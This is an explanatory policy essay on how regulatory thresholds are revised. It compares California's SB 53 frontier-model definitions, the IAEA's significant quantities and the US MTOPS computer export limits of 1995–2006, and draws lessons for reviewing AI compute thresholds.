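California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of how it defines frontier models and their developers, but only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. SB 53 gives elected politicians more control but makes it easier for the legislature to ignore a good recommendation.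 The legislature could at least require itself to vote on each one.

The IAEA could change its significant quantities more easily, since they are its own planning values, yet it has kept them for more than 40 years. Lowering them would add inspection costs and lead people to question conclusions the agency reached under the old values. Instead, the agency has started planning inspections for each country as a whole. This has probably improved safety more than halving the quantities would have, but it hasn't made them more accurate.

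### Computer exports from 1995 to 2006

For an example of a number that officials did revise often, a regulator can look at American limits on exporting powerful computers. The government worried that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It measured each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four groups. The third group contained about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. A civilian buyer there could get a computer without an export licence if it was below these limits:

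| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose unevenly, increasing 27-fold in just over six years and doubling about every 16 months on average. The government left it unchanged for nearly four years, then raised it twelvefold in eighteen months. An exporter planning a new product in 1999 could hardly have predicted what the limit would be when the product went on sale.

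Presidents could revise the number often because they didn't need a new law and computer makers kept asking for changes. After news broke in 1997 that an American company had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. The president could raise that figure, but Congress tried to slow revisions by making each increase wait 180 days to take effect.

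The delay became embarrassing in the autumn of 1999, when Apple released a desktop computer that exceeded the figure still in force. President Clinton had already announced a higher one. Apple advertised the machine as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress later cut the waiting period to 60 days. A compulsory delay gives legislators time to object, but it has to be short enough for the threshold to keep pace with the technology.

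Every revision in the table raised the limit, mainly because faster computers had become too widely available to control. This is a good reason to stop restricting a product, since a ban achieves little if buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. But wide availability doesn't show that the product has become less dangerous. American laboratories had designed most of the country's nuclear weapons on computers much slower than the 1995 limit. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the changes in 1998 and 2002 because officials hadn't properly analysed what foreign armed forces could do with the faster machines.

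A relative threshold for AI could go wrong in the same way, rising with the market while regulators forget the original concern. But a duty to test a model is still useful when similar models are on sale elsewhere, whereas an export ban mostly isn't. An AI regulator therefore has less reason to raise its threshold only because many models have passed it.

Frequent revision also couldn't fix a poor measure. The limits applied to individual machines, and by 2000 a buyer could connect many smaller computers, each below the limit, into a powerful cluster. The auditors concluded that year that the system was ineffective. In 2006, after a decade of adjusting the old number, the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only high-precision arithmetic and gave more weight to the specialised processors found in some supercomputers. A regulator that reviews a compute threshold should therefore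 check each time whether compute still separates the models it is worried about from the rest before deciding where to set the threshold.
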